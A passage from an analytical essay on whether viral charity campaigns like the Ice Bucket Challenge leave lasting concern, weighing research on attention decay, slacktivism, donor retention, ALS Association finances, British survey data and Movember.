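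Other fast-then-slow formulas fitted nearly as well, and one did slightly better for deaths and mass murders. Igarashi and colleagues also didn't follow individual readers, so the two groups are an assumption. Still, the switch came at almost the same time for all five kinds of event, so a week and a half is a reasonable guess for how long the intense phase lasts after sudden news. The Ice Bucket Challenge built up over weeks, and its decline may have been slower.

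The slow tail can be misleading, because some of it may have been there before the spike. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) averages mentions of 2,362 people after their deaths. The fast-fading part of the attention dropped below the constant part after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter, but the constant part seems to reflect fame people had built up during their lives. Similarly, ALS readership a year after the challenge is a gain only if it exceeds readership before the challenge. Van der Linden made this comparison and saw no gain.

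### Shorter peaks

Attention spikes also seem to be getting shorter. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, recorded the 50 most used hashtags on Twitter for every hour from 2013 to 2016, drawing on about 43 billion tweets. A hashtag that made the list spent an average of 17.5 hours on it over 2013, compared with 11.9 hours over 2016. The number of different hashtags that made the list each year rose from about 25,000 to 37,000. Hashtags peaked about as high as before, but they rose and fell faster.

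The researchers found similar trends in a century of phrases from books, four decades of cinema ticket sales, Google searches and Reddit comments. Wikipedia visits and citations of scientific papers showed hardly any change. The researchers suspect that people use Wikipedia and scientific papers more for knowledge and are less influenced there by what is popular.

To explain the trend, they modelled topics that compete for a limited supply of attention:

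**growth of a topic = production rate × current volume × (1 − boredom − competition)**

In a simple model by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, people imitate each other, so a topic that is already popular attracts more posts. As the audience takes in more about it, people get bored and posting declines, which leaves room for the next topic. When the researchers sped up both the production and the consumption of content, the simulated peaks became steeper but no higher, as on Twitter. This one change was enough to reproduce the pattern, but that doesn't rule out other causes, such as changes in how Twitter promoted hashtags. None of the data are more recent than 2018.

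Boredom also wears off in this model, so an old topic can come back. That suggests a campaign would do better to return after a break than to keep posting to a bored audience.

Companies' public statements follow the same spikes in attention. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) compares firms' statements on nine issues with 40 peaks in news coverage and 38 in Google searches. Statements on an issue jumped in the month of the peak and then gradually declined. A campaign that wants companies to back it publicly should therefore have its request ready before the peak. If it starts drafting the request later, most companies may have moved on to another issue by the time it is ready.

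### Do falling searches mean lost concern?

Van der Linden's graphs show that people stopped looking ALS up, but not whether they also stopped caring about it.

Suppose Daniel watches Priya's video and searches for "What is ALS?" that evening. What he reads upsets him, but he has no reason to search for it again. If ten million people did the same in August, searches would return to normal in September, whether or not those people still cared a year later.

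Searches also depend on the news. *What We Read, What We Search* (2018) describes an analysis of Ebola in the United States by Towers and colleagues, which found that news coverage was a significant driver of searches. When coverage drops, people see fewer headlines that prompt them to search, so searches can fall even if no one has changed their mind.

This close link to the news makes searches a good measure of attention. *Capturing Curiosity* found that a Google-based measure agreed with the amount of New York Times coverage of health care, global warming and terrorism. But the same link makes searches a less reliable measure of concern. Resources for the Future noted that environmental issues had received little prominent coverage after 1972, apart from the occasional oil spill. If Google had existed in 1976, an analyst looking only at searches would probably have concluded that Americans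 had lost interest in pollution, although the Harris polls showed the opposite.

High search numbers can also mislead. Many people who searched for "Ice Bucket Challenge" probably wanted to watch celebrities get soaked. Mellon notes in *Internet search data and issue salience* that media outlets and some researchers have used search data as a stand-in for public opinion without showing that searchers resemble the general public.

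The graphs are better evidence about active interest. If millions of people had started following ALS research, visits to the Wikipedia page should have stayed clearly above their old level, but van der Linden found that they hadn't. A smaller gain would be easy to miss. If 100,000 people had kept visiting the page once a month, they would have added about 3,300 visits a day, less than 1% of the height of a graph that goes up to 436,000.

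Only opinion surveys from before and after the challenge could show whether concern about ALS lasted.

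## Whether a small public act leads to larger ones

People who took the Ice Bucket Challenge did something for ALS patients in front of their friends, and that might affect what they do next, even after they stop reading about the disease. Suppose Daniel does the challenge in August, and in October a local ALS group asks him to spend a Saturday helping patients. Does having done the challenge make him more likely to agree, or less?

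Critics of online campaigns call easy public support slacktivism, a blend of "slacker" and "activism", and argue that it replaces more demanding help. In their view, Daniel wanted to help, or wanted his friends to see him helping, and a bucket of water has already satisfied that wish. Psychologists study a broader version of this idea called moral licensing, in which people who have just behaved well feel free to behave a bit worse.

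The rival prediction is that taking the Ice Bucket Challenge makes a participant more likely to help again. He has publicly shown that he supports ALS patients and may have started to see himself as a supporter, so refusing a later request would feel inconsistent. Salespeople use the same principle in the foot-in-the-door technique, asking for something small before something large. *Substitute or stepping stone?* (Schumann and Klein, 2015) cites experiments in which signing an online petition made people more willing to donate afterwards.

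### Poppies and comments

Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza published the best-known experiments on this question in 2014. In one, shortly before Remembrance Day in Canada, they gave some people a poppy to wear, others a poppy in an envelope and a third group nothing, then asked everyone to donate to help veterans. The people with a poppy in an envelope gave the most. The researchers argued that wearing a poppy already makes a good impression on others, which removes one reason to give, while accepting one privately makes people think about their own values.

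The people wearing a poppy did not give clearly less than the people who had received nothing, so the public gesture may have made no difference to how much they gave. Critics of slacktivism still often cite these experiments as proof that public gestures reduce later help.

Schumann and Klein did find a reduction. They first surveyed 620 Greenpeace supporters to see which behaviours group together. "Liking" posts and writing supportive messages formed one group, while signing petitions and donating each formed a separate group. They therefore used a written comment as the small act in three experiments with students at a Belgian university.

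The students answered questions about the environment, and the researchers told them their answers matched the views of an environmental group. After reading the group's website, half wrote a supportive comment for other members to see, tagged with some personal details. Everyone then read that companies wanted to build a highway where the group planned a nature reserve, and rated how willing they were to represent the group at a panel discussion. In the third experiment, all the students wrote a comment, but half read that the comment had secured the group's future and half read that it was not enough.

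| Students | What they rated, from 1 to 7 | Average in one group | Average in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | Willingness to join a panel discussion | 4.08 (wrote a comment) | 4.78 (wrote nothing) |
| 59 | Willingness to join a panel discussion | 3.56 (wrote a comment) | 4.28 (wrote nothing) |
| 48 | Willingness to join a demonstration | 3.66 (comment was enough) | 4.86 (comment was not enough) |

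The gaps in the first two experiments are about half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect, but they are very uncertain. Going by the reported statistics, the true gap in the first experiment could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 1.4 points. Apart from a paper petition in the third experiment, the students were also only rating what they might do, in the same session. Students who had read that their comment was not enough were about four times as likely to sign the petition.

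Every group in that third experiment wrote something, so it can't show that commenting reduces later help, but it does suggest that people do less when they think the job is done. The other two experiments fit this reading. In the first, students who had commented felt less responsible for supporting the group offline, and in the second, they felt no better about themselves than the others did. Schumann and Klein conclude that the students saw the comment as a real contribution to the group, which is a kinder explanation than the usual complaint that people click to feel good.

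### Replications and meta-analyses

*Symbolic Action Motivates Further Collective Action by Increasing Identification* (Bingley, Mirnajafi and colleagues, 2026) used a similar writing task with larger samples, 1,204 people over four studies, and registered its predictions in advance. The first study assigned 299 White Americans to write either an anonymous message supporting racial equality or a few lines about the local weather. Participants then chose which of five charities, if any, should receive 50 cents of the researchers' money. Those who wrote the supportive message were not clearly more or less likely to choose the racial-equality charity. They also felt no more a part of the cause, averaging 5.27 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.18 for those who wrote about the weather.

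This was not an exact repeat of the Belgian experiments, because the message was anonymous, the cause was different, and choosing a charity cost participants nothing. Still, if writing a few supportive words reliably made people less willing to help afterward, some sign of this should have appeared among 299 people.

In two of the other studies, Bingley and colleagues let participants choose whether to write a message. Writing voluntarily did strengthen people's sense of belonging to the cause, and people with a stronger sense of belonging were more likely to donate. Bingley and colleagues also found no support for the idea that writing a message relieves guilt and so reduces the urge to help. Letting people choose makes the task more like real life, but it makes cause and effect harder to separate, because researchers can randomly assign who is offered the chance to act but not who accepts.

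People's motives may also affect whether a small act leads to more support. Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues (2022) had people wear a badge or write a slogan for blood donation in *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* Pooling three studies, they found that prompting people to think about helping others rather than making a good impression generally led to more support after the small act.

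Researchers have run many more experiments on moral licensing, but reviewers have disagreed about whether the effect exists. *Licensing via Credentials* reports that published averages ranged from 0.18 to 0.32 standard deviations. However, journals are more likely to print positive results, and when reviewers corrected for this, one method gave 0.18 and another gave −0.05, which is practically zero.

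*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation for the disagreement. It combines 115 experiments, with 21,770 participants in total, and sorts the experiments by whether anyone could see what participants did.

| | Licensing effect before correction | Licensing effect after correcting for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Participants observed | 0.65 | 0.51 |
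| Participants not observed | 0.13 | −0.01 |

If the 0.51 is right, about 70% of people in a comparison group would behave better than the average person who had just done a good deed with others watching. A good deed done without an audience would make no difference to later behavior. Rotella and colleagues think licensing is mostly about reputation. On their account, once Daniel's friends have seen him being generous, he can be a little less generous and still look good. That would also explain why many replications failed after psychologists moved their experiments online, where participants usually sit alone.

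I would not apply the 0.51 to a viral campaign. Rotella and colleagues compared experiments with one another, and the ones with an audience may have differed in other ways. The later behaviour included cheating and biased hiring, which are very different from declining to volunteer. Rotella and colleagues also searched for terms such as "moral licensing" and "moral credentials", so they may have missed experiments designed to study commitment.

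### Save Darfur on Facebook

Outside the laboratory, the most detailed record comes from the Save Darfur "Cause", a Facebook page whose members could invite friends and donate. It was about Darfur, the region of western Sudan where a government campaign against rebels led to mass killing. *The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) draws on the page's complete history. Between May 2007 and January 2010, the page gained 1,174,612 members and raised $90,776, less than eight cents per member.

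Lewis and colleagues looked at the nearly 1.1 million people who had joined at least 300 days before the records ended, so that everyone in the group had had time to act. Of these, 72.19% never recruited anyone and 99.76% never donated through the page. Nearly 95% of the donors gave only once.

A small share of members did much of the recruiting. One member recruited 1,196 others. When Lewis and colleagues removed the most influential 1% of members and everyone they had directly or indirectly recruited, 63% of the membership and 47% of the money disappeared. This probably overstates their influence, since some of their recruits would have joined through another friend.

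The odds of donating were about 3.6 times as high for members who had found the page on their own as for those who had joined at a friend's invitation. This is a concern for any campaign that relies on nominations, because invitations brought in four-fifths of the members, but those members tended to be less committed.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that Facebook "conjured an illusion of activism". They point out that 2% to 8% of people typically respond to letters asking for donations, while only 0.24% of the Facebook members donated, and that the Save Darfur campaign raised more than $1 million by post in the 2008 fiscal year alone. But charities choose whom to write to, often people who have given before, and their letters ask for money, whereas the Facebook members had only clicked a button.

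### What the members would have done otherwise

The Darfur figures show that joining was a poor sign of willingness to donate, but they can't establish whether joining made anyone less willing, because nobody knows what the same people would have given without the page.

About 2,600 of the members in the main analysis donated, but Facebook's records don't show how many would have donated without the page. If only 1,000 would have, the page more than doubled the number of donors. If 2,600 would have, it had no effect on the number, and if 10,000 would have, it reduced the number by about three-quarters. The records also leave out any member who joined online and later sent a cheque by post.

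People who join a campaign are not a random sample, so their later behaviour reflects both selection (who they already were) and the effect of joining. Joining took one click, which attracted many people with only a mild interest in Darfur. Most of them probably would have given nothing anyway, in which case the click did not replace a donation.

Selection can also make small acts look more effective than they are. *It's more than just a click* (2015) defends online activism with a survey of Greenpeace supporters. The most committed supporters clicked and "liked" most often, and those who did so more also expected to do more offline. But committed supporters are more active in general, and they might have gone to the same protests if Greenpeace had no Facebook page.

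### Six million people reached, 30 pledges

Users of a fundraising app called HelpAttack! pledged to give a small sum, such as 20 cents, each time they posted on Facebook or Twitter. They could announce the pledge to their contacts, and they could delete it later without paying. *Viral Altruism?* (Lacetera, Macis and Mele, 2014) analysed 3,460 pledges from 820 users and found that people who announced their pledges deleted them more often. But users chose whether to announce, and those who did may have differed from the others to begin with, so it could be badly misleading to read this result as slacktivism, with people taking the credit and keeping the money.

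The pattern reversed when the analysis controlled for differences between users, in effect comparing pledges a person had announced with pledges the same person had kept private. Announcing a pledge was then associated with a 14-percentage-point lower chance of deleting it. Less reliable people seem to have announced their pledges more often, but announcing a pledge may have helped people keep it. Even this comparison is not conclusive, since users may have announced the pledges they cared about most.

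In the summer of 2012, the researchers ran Facebook advertisements asking people to use the app to donate to Heifer International, a charity that gives farm animals to poor families.

| Response | Number of people or responses |
|---|---|
| Reached by the campaign | about 6.4 million |
| Clicked | almost 6,000 |
| Liked | 2,008 |
| Shared | 303 |
| Commented | 213 |
| Pledged money | 30 |

The advertisements cost $13.50 for every dollar they raised. As with Darfur, though, the gap between 2,008 likes and 30 pledges doesn't show that liking replaced giving, because nobody randomly prevented some users from clicking "like" to see whether they would donate instead. Users also had other reasons not to give. The app took an 8.25% fee, and in a separate survey of about 1,600 Americans, a fee and a middleman each reduced people's stated willingness to donate.

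The researchers randomised whether the app announced a donor's pledge. They could use 25 pledges for this test. The app told the 2,275 friends of 13 donors about the pledge and did not announce the other 12 pledges. None of the friends in either group pledged. In the earlier records, contacts had made about five follow-on pledges for every 100 original ones. In the published version, Lacetera, Macis and Mele (2016) conclude that those follow-on pledges probably occurred because friends are alike, not because they influenced each other.

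They may be right, but 13 donors are too few to tell. At a rate of five follow-on pledges per 100 announcements, 13 announcements would produce 0.7 on average. So even if friends had caused every follow-on pledge in the earlier records, the experiment would have had about an even chance of finding none. It provides good evidence that very few people who see an advertisement like this will donate, but hardly any evidence about what happens after a friend donates.

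### What weak supporters add

Someone who never donates or marches can still pass a message on. *The Critical Periphery in the Growth of Social Protests* (Barberá, Wang and colleagues, 2015) uses 30 million tweets about the 2013 Gezi Park protests in Istanbul to try to measure how much such sharing matters. Turkish television largely ignored the protests at first, so many people depended on Twitter for news.

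The researchers sorted accounts into layers by repeatedly removing those with the fewest retweet connections. The innermost layers contained the largest share of people tweeting from the park, and the outer layers contained people who had retweeted once or twice. Barberá and colleagues then calculated how much the protesters' reach, measured by adding up everyone's followers, would fall without the outer layers. Removing the outermost five cut reach by slightly more than half. Removing three layers cut it by about half for tweets about the Occupy movement and the Spanish Indignados in May 2012.

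This result suggests that weak supporters do contribute something, but it is less surprising than it sounds. Accounts in the outer layers had about as many followers on average as accounts in the core, and the two outermost layers contained 53% of all participants, so removing more than half of the accounts was bound to remove a large share of the followers.

Like Team Human's subscriber total, this measure of reach counts some people several times and includes others who may never have seen the message. Barberá and colleagues also describe the May 2012 protests as less successful than an earlier round at mobilising people and raising awareness, even though the outer layers also supplied about half of the reach in May. A large periphery can spread a message widely without producing a large protest. Similarly, the Kony 2012 video was far more successful than the street event it promoted.

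### When each prediction holds

A small act can replace a larger one only if the person would otherwise have done the larger one. Substitution is therefore mainly a risk among existing sympathisers, like the Belgian students, most of whom already cared about the environment.

Suppose a campaign has 10,000 committed supporters, 5% of whom would phone their legislator. The campaign launches an online pledge, some supporters decide that signing it is enough, and the share who phone drops to 4%, a loss of 100 calls. If the pledge also attracts 200,000 people who would never have phoned otherwise, only 0.05% of them need to phone to replace those calls. The donation rate among Save Darfur members was almost five times that. Phoning is not the same as donating, and some of the Darfur donors would have given anyway, but the example shows how a campaign could discourage some of its best supporters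 from phoning and still generate more calls overall.

Among people who might do more, a small act seems most likely to replace larger ones when others are watching, when the person mainly wants to make a good impression, and when the act seems to have solved the problem. It seems more likely to lead to larger ones when people choose it freely and because they care about the cause. More experiments support the effect of being watched than any of the others, while the evidence on free choice comes mainly from two studies. None of these experiments followed people for a year, and Schumann and Klein expect any reduction in helping to wear off as the wish to help returns.

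A nomination creates several of the conditions that favour substitution. Daniel's friends are watching, he is partly trying to avoid embarrassment, and he didn't really volunteer. The social pressure that makes a challenge spread may also make participants less likely to do more afterwards, although none of these researchers tested nominations directly.

Organisers can't remove the audience from a viral challenge, but they can choose what to tell participants afterwards. Telling people who sign an AI petition that their signatures have already made the difference, for example, could make them less willing to take further action. The Belgian students who read that kind of message were the least willing to demonstrate.

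## Whether donors keep giving after the peak

A second donation is a useful sign that a campaign left something behind, because people usually make it after their friends have stopped watching. Fundraisers track such gifts with the donor retention rate, the share of one year's donors who give again to the same organisation the next year:

**retention rate = last year's donors who gave again this year ÷ all of last year's donors**

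If 1,000 people gave to a charity in 2024 and 430 of them gave again in 2025, its retention rate is 43%. The rate counts people, so someone who gave $100 and then $5 still counts as retained.

### How many first-time donors give again

The Fundraising Effectiveness Project, which pools records from more than 15,000 nonprofits, put overall donor retention at 43.3% in 2025, according to NonProfit PRO's *Fundraising Growth in 2025 Continues to Mask a Shrinking Donor Base*. That average combines loyal supporters with people who have given only once. NonProfit PRO's *M+R Benchmarks 2026* (2026) summarises a study of 180 nonprofits by the consultancy M+R, in which 24% of new online donors gave again, compared with 66% of those who had given before.

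NonProfit PRO's *Donor Losses Slow as Fundraising Strength Holds Into Third Quarter* reports that only 14% of the donors whom charities gained in 2024 had given again by the end of September 2025. The full-year figure must be higher, because the nonprofits in M+R's study received 37% of their annual online revenue in December.

In 2014, the year of the Ice Bucket Challenge, the software company Blackbaud found that 27% of first-time donors to charities gave again to the same charity, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *After Windfall, ALS Group Grapples With 2.4-Million Donor Dilemma* (2014). A campaign that loses about three-quarters of its new donors within a year is therefore doing about as well as most charities.

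Small donors are especially hard to keep. In the first three months of 2026, 10% of people who give $100 or less gave again, compared with 18% of all donors, according to NonProfit PRO's *Repeat and Recaptured Donors Power Growth on a Shrinking Donor Base* (2026). M+R's director of data analytics warns that people who give in an emergency are much harder to keep than monthly donors.

In M+R's study, 71% of monthly donors were still giving after 12 months, and 54% of monthly gifts were still active after two years. People who sign up for monthly gifts are probably keener to begin with. Their gifts also continue until they cancel, so they don't have to decide to give again. A viral campaign that asked for $4 a month instead of $46 once would probably get fewer donors and keep more of them, though I wouldn't expect people to fill in a direct debit form right after an ice bucket challenge.

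### Who the new ALS donors were

The ALS Association's 2.5 million new donors were generally younger than its earlier donors and less attached to the cause. Before the challenge, the largest group of donors was aged 45 to 64 and most likely had a personal connection to the disease, according to The NonProfit Times' *Refilling The Ice Bucket*. Within months, the largest group was aged 18 to 34 and had a much weaker attachment to the cause. *The ALS Ice Bucket Donor Retention Challenge* (Kanter, 2014) reports, from an interview with the Association's chief executive, that the average donor age fell from 50 to 34.

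Lance Slaughter, the executive responsible for fundraising, told The NonProfit Times that the new donors were "much more accountable to the person who challenged them" than to the Association. Daniel, for example, gave because Priya named him. He has met her challenge, and a letter from a charity in Washington doesn't put him under the same pressure.

Fundraising experts urged the Association to move quickly. Roger Craver, who wrote a book on donor retention, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it should thank people within 48 hours and ask for money right away. Others thought it should focus on the few donors likely to give again. Kevin MacDonell, a university fundraiser, suggested using data to find the most promising 5% and contacting them several times.

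The Association phoned and wrote to people who had given more than $1,000. Over six weeks it thanked everyone else, surveyed them and sent them some information about the disease, without asking for money. Its head of communications said it didn't want to look too opportunistic. Asking sooner might have kept more people giving, or it might have annoyed them. The Association could have found out by asking a random half of its donors sooner, but there is no sign that it did.

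The stakes were large. Dividing $115 million by 2.5 million donors gives an average of $46. Each 1% of donors who gave the same amount again would therefore bring in:

**25,000 donors × $46 = $1.15 million a year**

At an ordinary retention rate of 24%, 600,000 people would have given again, for a total of $27.6 million. That is more than the Association's national office received in contributions in the year before the challenge.

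However, only 600,000 of the new donors had agreed to further contact. If the Association could ask only those people and 24% of them gave, it would have had 144,000 repeat donors, or 5.8% of all the new donors, and raised $6.6 million. Low retention after a viral campaign may therefore reflect a lack of permission to contact donors as well as a loss of interest. An AI campaign has the same reason to collect an email address with each signature.

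### The second August

In August 2015, ALS groups tried to make the Ice Bucket Challenge a yearly event, with the slogan "Every August until a cure". They had three patients who had helped spread the original, Pat Quinn, Pete Frates and Anthony Senerchia, open the campaign, and held an event at the Boston Red Sox's stadium. The ALS Association had received $500,000 by 26 August, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In a Second Go-Around, Response to ‘Ice-Bucket Challenge’ Is Muted* (2015). Van der Linden's article in Scientific American puts the amount raised in the 2015 campaign at about $1 million, or 0.9% of the 2014 total.

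The money came from several thousand donors, according to International Business Times' *Ice Bucket Challenge 2015* (2015), compared with 1.7 million new donors in the same period of 2014. Even if 10,000 people gave and all of them had taken part the year before, they would be only 0.4% of the people the Association had gained.

The ALS Therapy Development Institute, a smaller nonprofit biotech firm, had a similar experience. It gained 60,000 first-time donors and $4 million from the original challenge. Its vice-president Rob Goldstein told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it had "hundreds of returning donors" in August 2015. That is at most 1.7% of those new donors, though some of the others may have given at another time of year. Goldstein also said that journalists and potential corporate partners had shown surprisingly little interest, because they wanted to wait and see what happened.

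Barbara Newhouse, the ALS Association's chief executive, reasonably said that 2014 was not a realistic point of comparison. In the same weeks of 2013, with no challenge, the Association had raised $2.8 million. An extra $500,000 to $1 million would be a respectable result for an ordinary summer event, and would look like a failure only to someone who expected the 2014 audience to return.

In spring 2025, students at the University of South Carolina revived the Ice Bucket Challenge, with much the same rules, for Active Minds, a charity concerned with young people's mental health. They had hoped to raise a few hundred dollars and raised hundreds of thousands. The challenge probably worked again partly because there was a new group of people who had never done it, since a 20-year-old student in 2025 had been about nine during the original. But the revival raised money for a different cause,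 so its success is poor evidence that concern about ALS had lasted.

### Did the Association's income stay higher?

Commentators disagree about what happened to the Association's income after the peak. Van der Linden wrote that it fell back to its earlier level despite the relaunch. James Surowiecki, an economics writer at the New Yorker, argued that annual donations had stayed about 25% higher, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Ice-Bucket Challenge No ‘Fad’ but a Lasting Success* (2016) reports. According to Sohn's *The Ice Bucket Challenge delivers* (Nature, 2017), donations had dropped to near their old level by September 2014 and were slightly higher three years later.

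The Association's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Assn*, largely settle the question. They report contributions to the national office by financial year. Each year ends in January, so the challenge falls in the year to January 2015.

| Financial year ending January | Contributions |
|---|---|
| 2012 | $19.1 million |
| 2013 | $19.4 million |
| 2014 | $23.5 million |
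| 2015 (Ice Bucket Challenge) | $137.9 million |
| 2016 | $23.5 million |
| 2017 | $27.4 million |
| 2018 | $23.2 million |

In the first full year after the challenge, contributions were about $30,000 lower than in the last year before it, the year to January 2014, so van der Linden is right on that comparison. But they were 22% higher than the average of the two years before that, which is close to Surowiecki's figure.

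Averages over several years are a better guide than single years, which a few large gifts can distort. Contributions averaged $20.7 million in the three years before the ALS Ice Bucket Challenge and $24.7 million in the three years after it, a rise of about 20%. Inflation accounts for roughly a quarter of that rise. The rest can't all be attributed to the challenge, because contributions had already risen by 21% in the year before it.

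Early reports were more hopeful. In July 2015 The Chronicle of Philanthropy wrote that the national office was raising about $500,000 a month more than before the challenge. That rate would have added $6 million over a full year, but the filing for that year shows no gain over the last year before the challenge. Either the increase disappeared in the following months or the Chronicle was comparing against an earlier period when the office raised less.

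The filings also allow a rough estimate of how many challenge donors kept giving. The next table starts with 2.5 million people giving $46 each and assumes that 24% give again in the first year and 66% of the remaining donors give again each year after that. The last column shows how much actual contributions exceeded the average for the three years before the challenge.

| Year after the challenge | Donors left at typical rates | Their gifts | Actual rise in contributions |
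|---|---|---|---|
| First | 600,000 | $27.6 million | $2.8 million |
| Second | 396,000 | $18.2 million | $6.7 million |
| Third | 261,000 | $12.0 million | $2.5 million |

The actual rise averages $4 million a year. If all of it came from challenge donors who gave $46 again, about 88,000 of them, or 3.5%, were still giving. This estimate could be too high, because the Association's income was already growing. It could also be too low, because large gifts pull up the average and a typical participant may have given much less than $46. If repeat donors gave $10 each, it would take about 400,000 of them, or 16%, to produce the same rise. The estimate also leaves out gifts to the Association's local chapters. Still, the national office received far less than it would have if donors had returned at ordinary rates and given $46 each.

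Contributions later grew to $37.6 million in the year to January 2022, 60% more than in the last year before the challenge. The ALS Association says the challenge helped increase its revenue. That could be true even if hardly any challenge donors gave again, because a charity with more staff can raise more money from new donors. The national office's spending on non-executive salaries more than doubled between the year of the challenge and the year to January 2022. But many other things could also have affected donations over those seven years.

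After that, the filings can't be compared with earlier ones because the Association was merging with its chapters. BBB Wise Giving Alliance, which monitors charities, mentions a merger in its review of the accounts for the year to January 2023. *The ice bucket challenge is back* (Casey, 2024) describes the tenth-anniversary relaunch, which came after this change, so total contributions can't show how well the relaunch did.

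### A million more British donors, for a year

An ALS charity's accounts leave out people who started giving to other charities. Fazio, Reggiani and Scervini (2023), in *Social media charity campaigns and pro-social behaviour*, looked for such people in Britain, where the Ice Bucket Challenge was, if anything, more popular than in the United States. They used Understanding Society, a repeated survey of the same people, and followed 30,401 participants over an average of 3.3 interviews each.

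The survey didn't ask who had taken part in the challenge. Fazio and colleagues therefore treated everyone who had a social media account in the interviews around 2014 as exposed, and everyone else as not exposed. About 56% of the sample had an account. The comparison works like this:

**effect = change among people with an account − change among people without one**

Suppose the share who give to charity rises from 70% to 74% among account holders and from 73% to 74% among everyone else. The estimated effect is 4 − 1 = 3 percentage points. The method compares each person with their own earlier answers, so the groups' different starting levels don't matter. Fazio and colleagues also adjusted for changes in income, marital status, employment and the number of children in the household.

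Survey respondents reported whether they had given money to any charity, or volunteered for any organisation, in the last 12 months. The table shows the estimated effects relative to 2010–11, by year of interview. Each year runs from July to June.

| Year of interview | Gave to charity (percentage points) | Volunteered (percentage points) | Yearly amount among those giving £100 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
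| 2011–12 | −1.7 | −2.6 | +£0.32 |
| 2012–13 | −1.2 | +1.1 | +£0.05 |
| 2013–14 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −£0.03 |
| **2014–15** | **+3.0** | **+2.7** | **+£2.48** |
| 2015–16 | +1.5 | +0.7 | +£2.20 |
| 2016–17 | −0.9 | +1.2 | +£3.65 |
| 2017–18 | −0.6 | +1.4 | +£2.59 |

In the year of the challenge, the share of people who gave rose by 3 percentage points from its usual level of about 72%. The share who volunteered rose by 2.7 points from about 21%, a larger relative increase. Trust in neighbours also rose slightly, by 0.04 on a five-point scale. Fazio and colleagues estimate that the challenge led about a million Britons to donate. By the following year, none of the three effects was statistically distinguishable from zero, and they conclude that the effects lasted less than a year.

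Volunteering rose, but only among people who had also donated. This is evidence against the critics of slacktivism, because volunteering should have fallen if pouring the water had satisfied people's wish to help.

It is safer to say that the rise in giving was gone within two years than within one. For giving in 2015–16, the plausible range runs from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 4.6, so the original 3-point effect could have survived. For 2016–17, the range runs from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 1.1, so a 3-point effect is no longer plausible. The later estimates for volunteering are all positive but too uncertain to show whether there was a lasting effect.

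The original effect may also have been smaller than the estimated million extra donors. The Motor Neurone Disease Association, the British charity that the challenge supported, received about 750,000 donations in August 2014, and most of those donors would probably have given to some charity that year anyway, as most Britons do. Gifts to other charities seem unlikely to make up the difference. A figure of around 400,000 seems more likely and is within the survey's margin of error.

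Timing is also a problem, because someone interviewed in September 2014 was answering about the previous 12 months. Those months included the "no make-up selfie" craze of March 2014, in which women posted bare-faced photographs and raised £8 million for Cancer Research UK. Account holders were more exposed to that campaign too, so some of the 3 points may be due to it instead. For volunteering, there was a 2.6-point gap in the other direction in 2011–12, when there was no challenge to explain it.

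### The small donors who may have stayed

One result seems to have lasted. Among people who gave £100 or less a year, account holders gave about £2.50 more in 2014–15, and the gap was still there in later years. Fazio and colleagues suggest that some of these people kept giving to the same charity or to similar campaigns.

The later gap is statistically significant only in 2016–17, when it was £3.65. The effect of a single summer should shrink with time, so it's odd that the clearest result comes two years later and is larger than the first. The £100 limit is also a problem because the group's membership depends on the giving being measured. A person whose giving rises from £90 to £110 drops out of the group.

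Even so, I wouldn't dismiss the result. All three estimates from before the challenge are close to zero, and all four from 2014–15 onwards are between £2 and £4. A small, steady effect would produce this pattern in a survey too imprecise to detect it every year. The amount is also plausible, since the usual Ice Bucket donation in Britain was £5 and only some account holders would have started giving.

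Fazio and colleagues found no significant rise in the amount given across all donors. If the persistence is real, it amounts to a couple of pounds a year from small donors.

### Outside pressure and Movember

Van der Linden attributes the quick drop-off to the challenge's reliance on external motives, such as pressure from friends and the wish to complete a dare. These work only while the pressure lasts, which for a summer challenge is a few weeks. People with internal motives, who care about the cause or see it as part of who they are, have a reason to continue. He adds that competitions can weaken internal motives by turning a moral question into a game.

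He had found a similar pattern in a month-long energy-saving competition between university students. Sohn reports that students motivated by prizes used much less energy for the first three weeks but had returned to their original usage by the end. If only outside incentives mattered, the savings should have lasted until the competition ended, so the early relapse suggests that the novelty also wore off.

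His example of a campaign that lasted is Movember, in which men grow moustaches every November to raise money for men's health. It began in Australia in 2003 with 30 people, and early donations came to A$54,000. In 2014 it had about 5 million members worldwide and raised A$136 million. Donations roughly doubled every year on average, which is fast growth, but much slower than the 36-fold rise in the ALS Association's August donations between 2013 and 2014, during the Ice Bucket Challenge.

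Van der Linden suggests two reasons why Movember has lasted. It happens every year, whereas the Ice Bucket Challenge is over for a participant once they have poured the water. Wearing a moustache for a month can also lead a man to see himself as part of a movement. Van der Linden told Sohn that the Ice Bucket Challenge asked people to give to a cause outside their own experience, and people often feel that one gesture is enough for a rare or distant problem.

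The comparison is suggestive, but it involves only two campaigns that differ in many ways. Movember deals with illnesses that any man might get, and it had a decade to build an organisation. It also involves plenty of social pressure, because a new moustache is at least as visible as a video and invites comments for a month, and the donors are friends. So we can't conclude from Movember that campaigns last without social pressure.

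A yearly date isn't enough by itself either. The ALS groups copied Movember when they chose "Every August until a cure", but only several thousand people donated. Perhaps the habit has to form while a campaign is still small. In Movember's early years, most participants must have known someone who took it seriously, and participants could bring in a few new people each November. The Ice Bucket Challenge reached its whole audience in one summer, before it had regular participants who could show newcomers that it was a yearly event.

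Movember's totals also don't show its retention rate. It could raise the same amount every year from the same men or from new ones, and the implications for lasting concern would be very different. The Movember foundation says that 75% of participants became more aware of men's health problems and that six in ten sought medical advice, but these figures are self-reported and have no comparison group. Van der Linden's figures end in 2014.

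### A counter that goes up by one

Tree-planting drives rely much less on pressure from friends. MrBeast and Rober ran Team Trees with the Arbor Day Foundation, a US tree-planting charity, and aimed to reach 20 million trees by the start of 2020. Its website showed a running total and listed recent and large donors. Elon Musk gave $1 million, and the head of the software company Shopify gave one dollar more.

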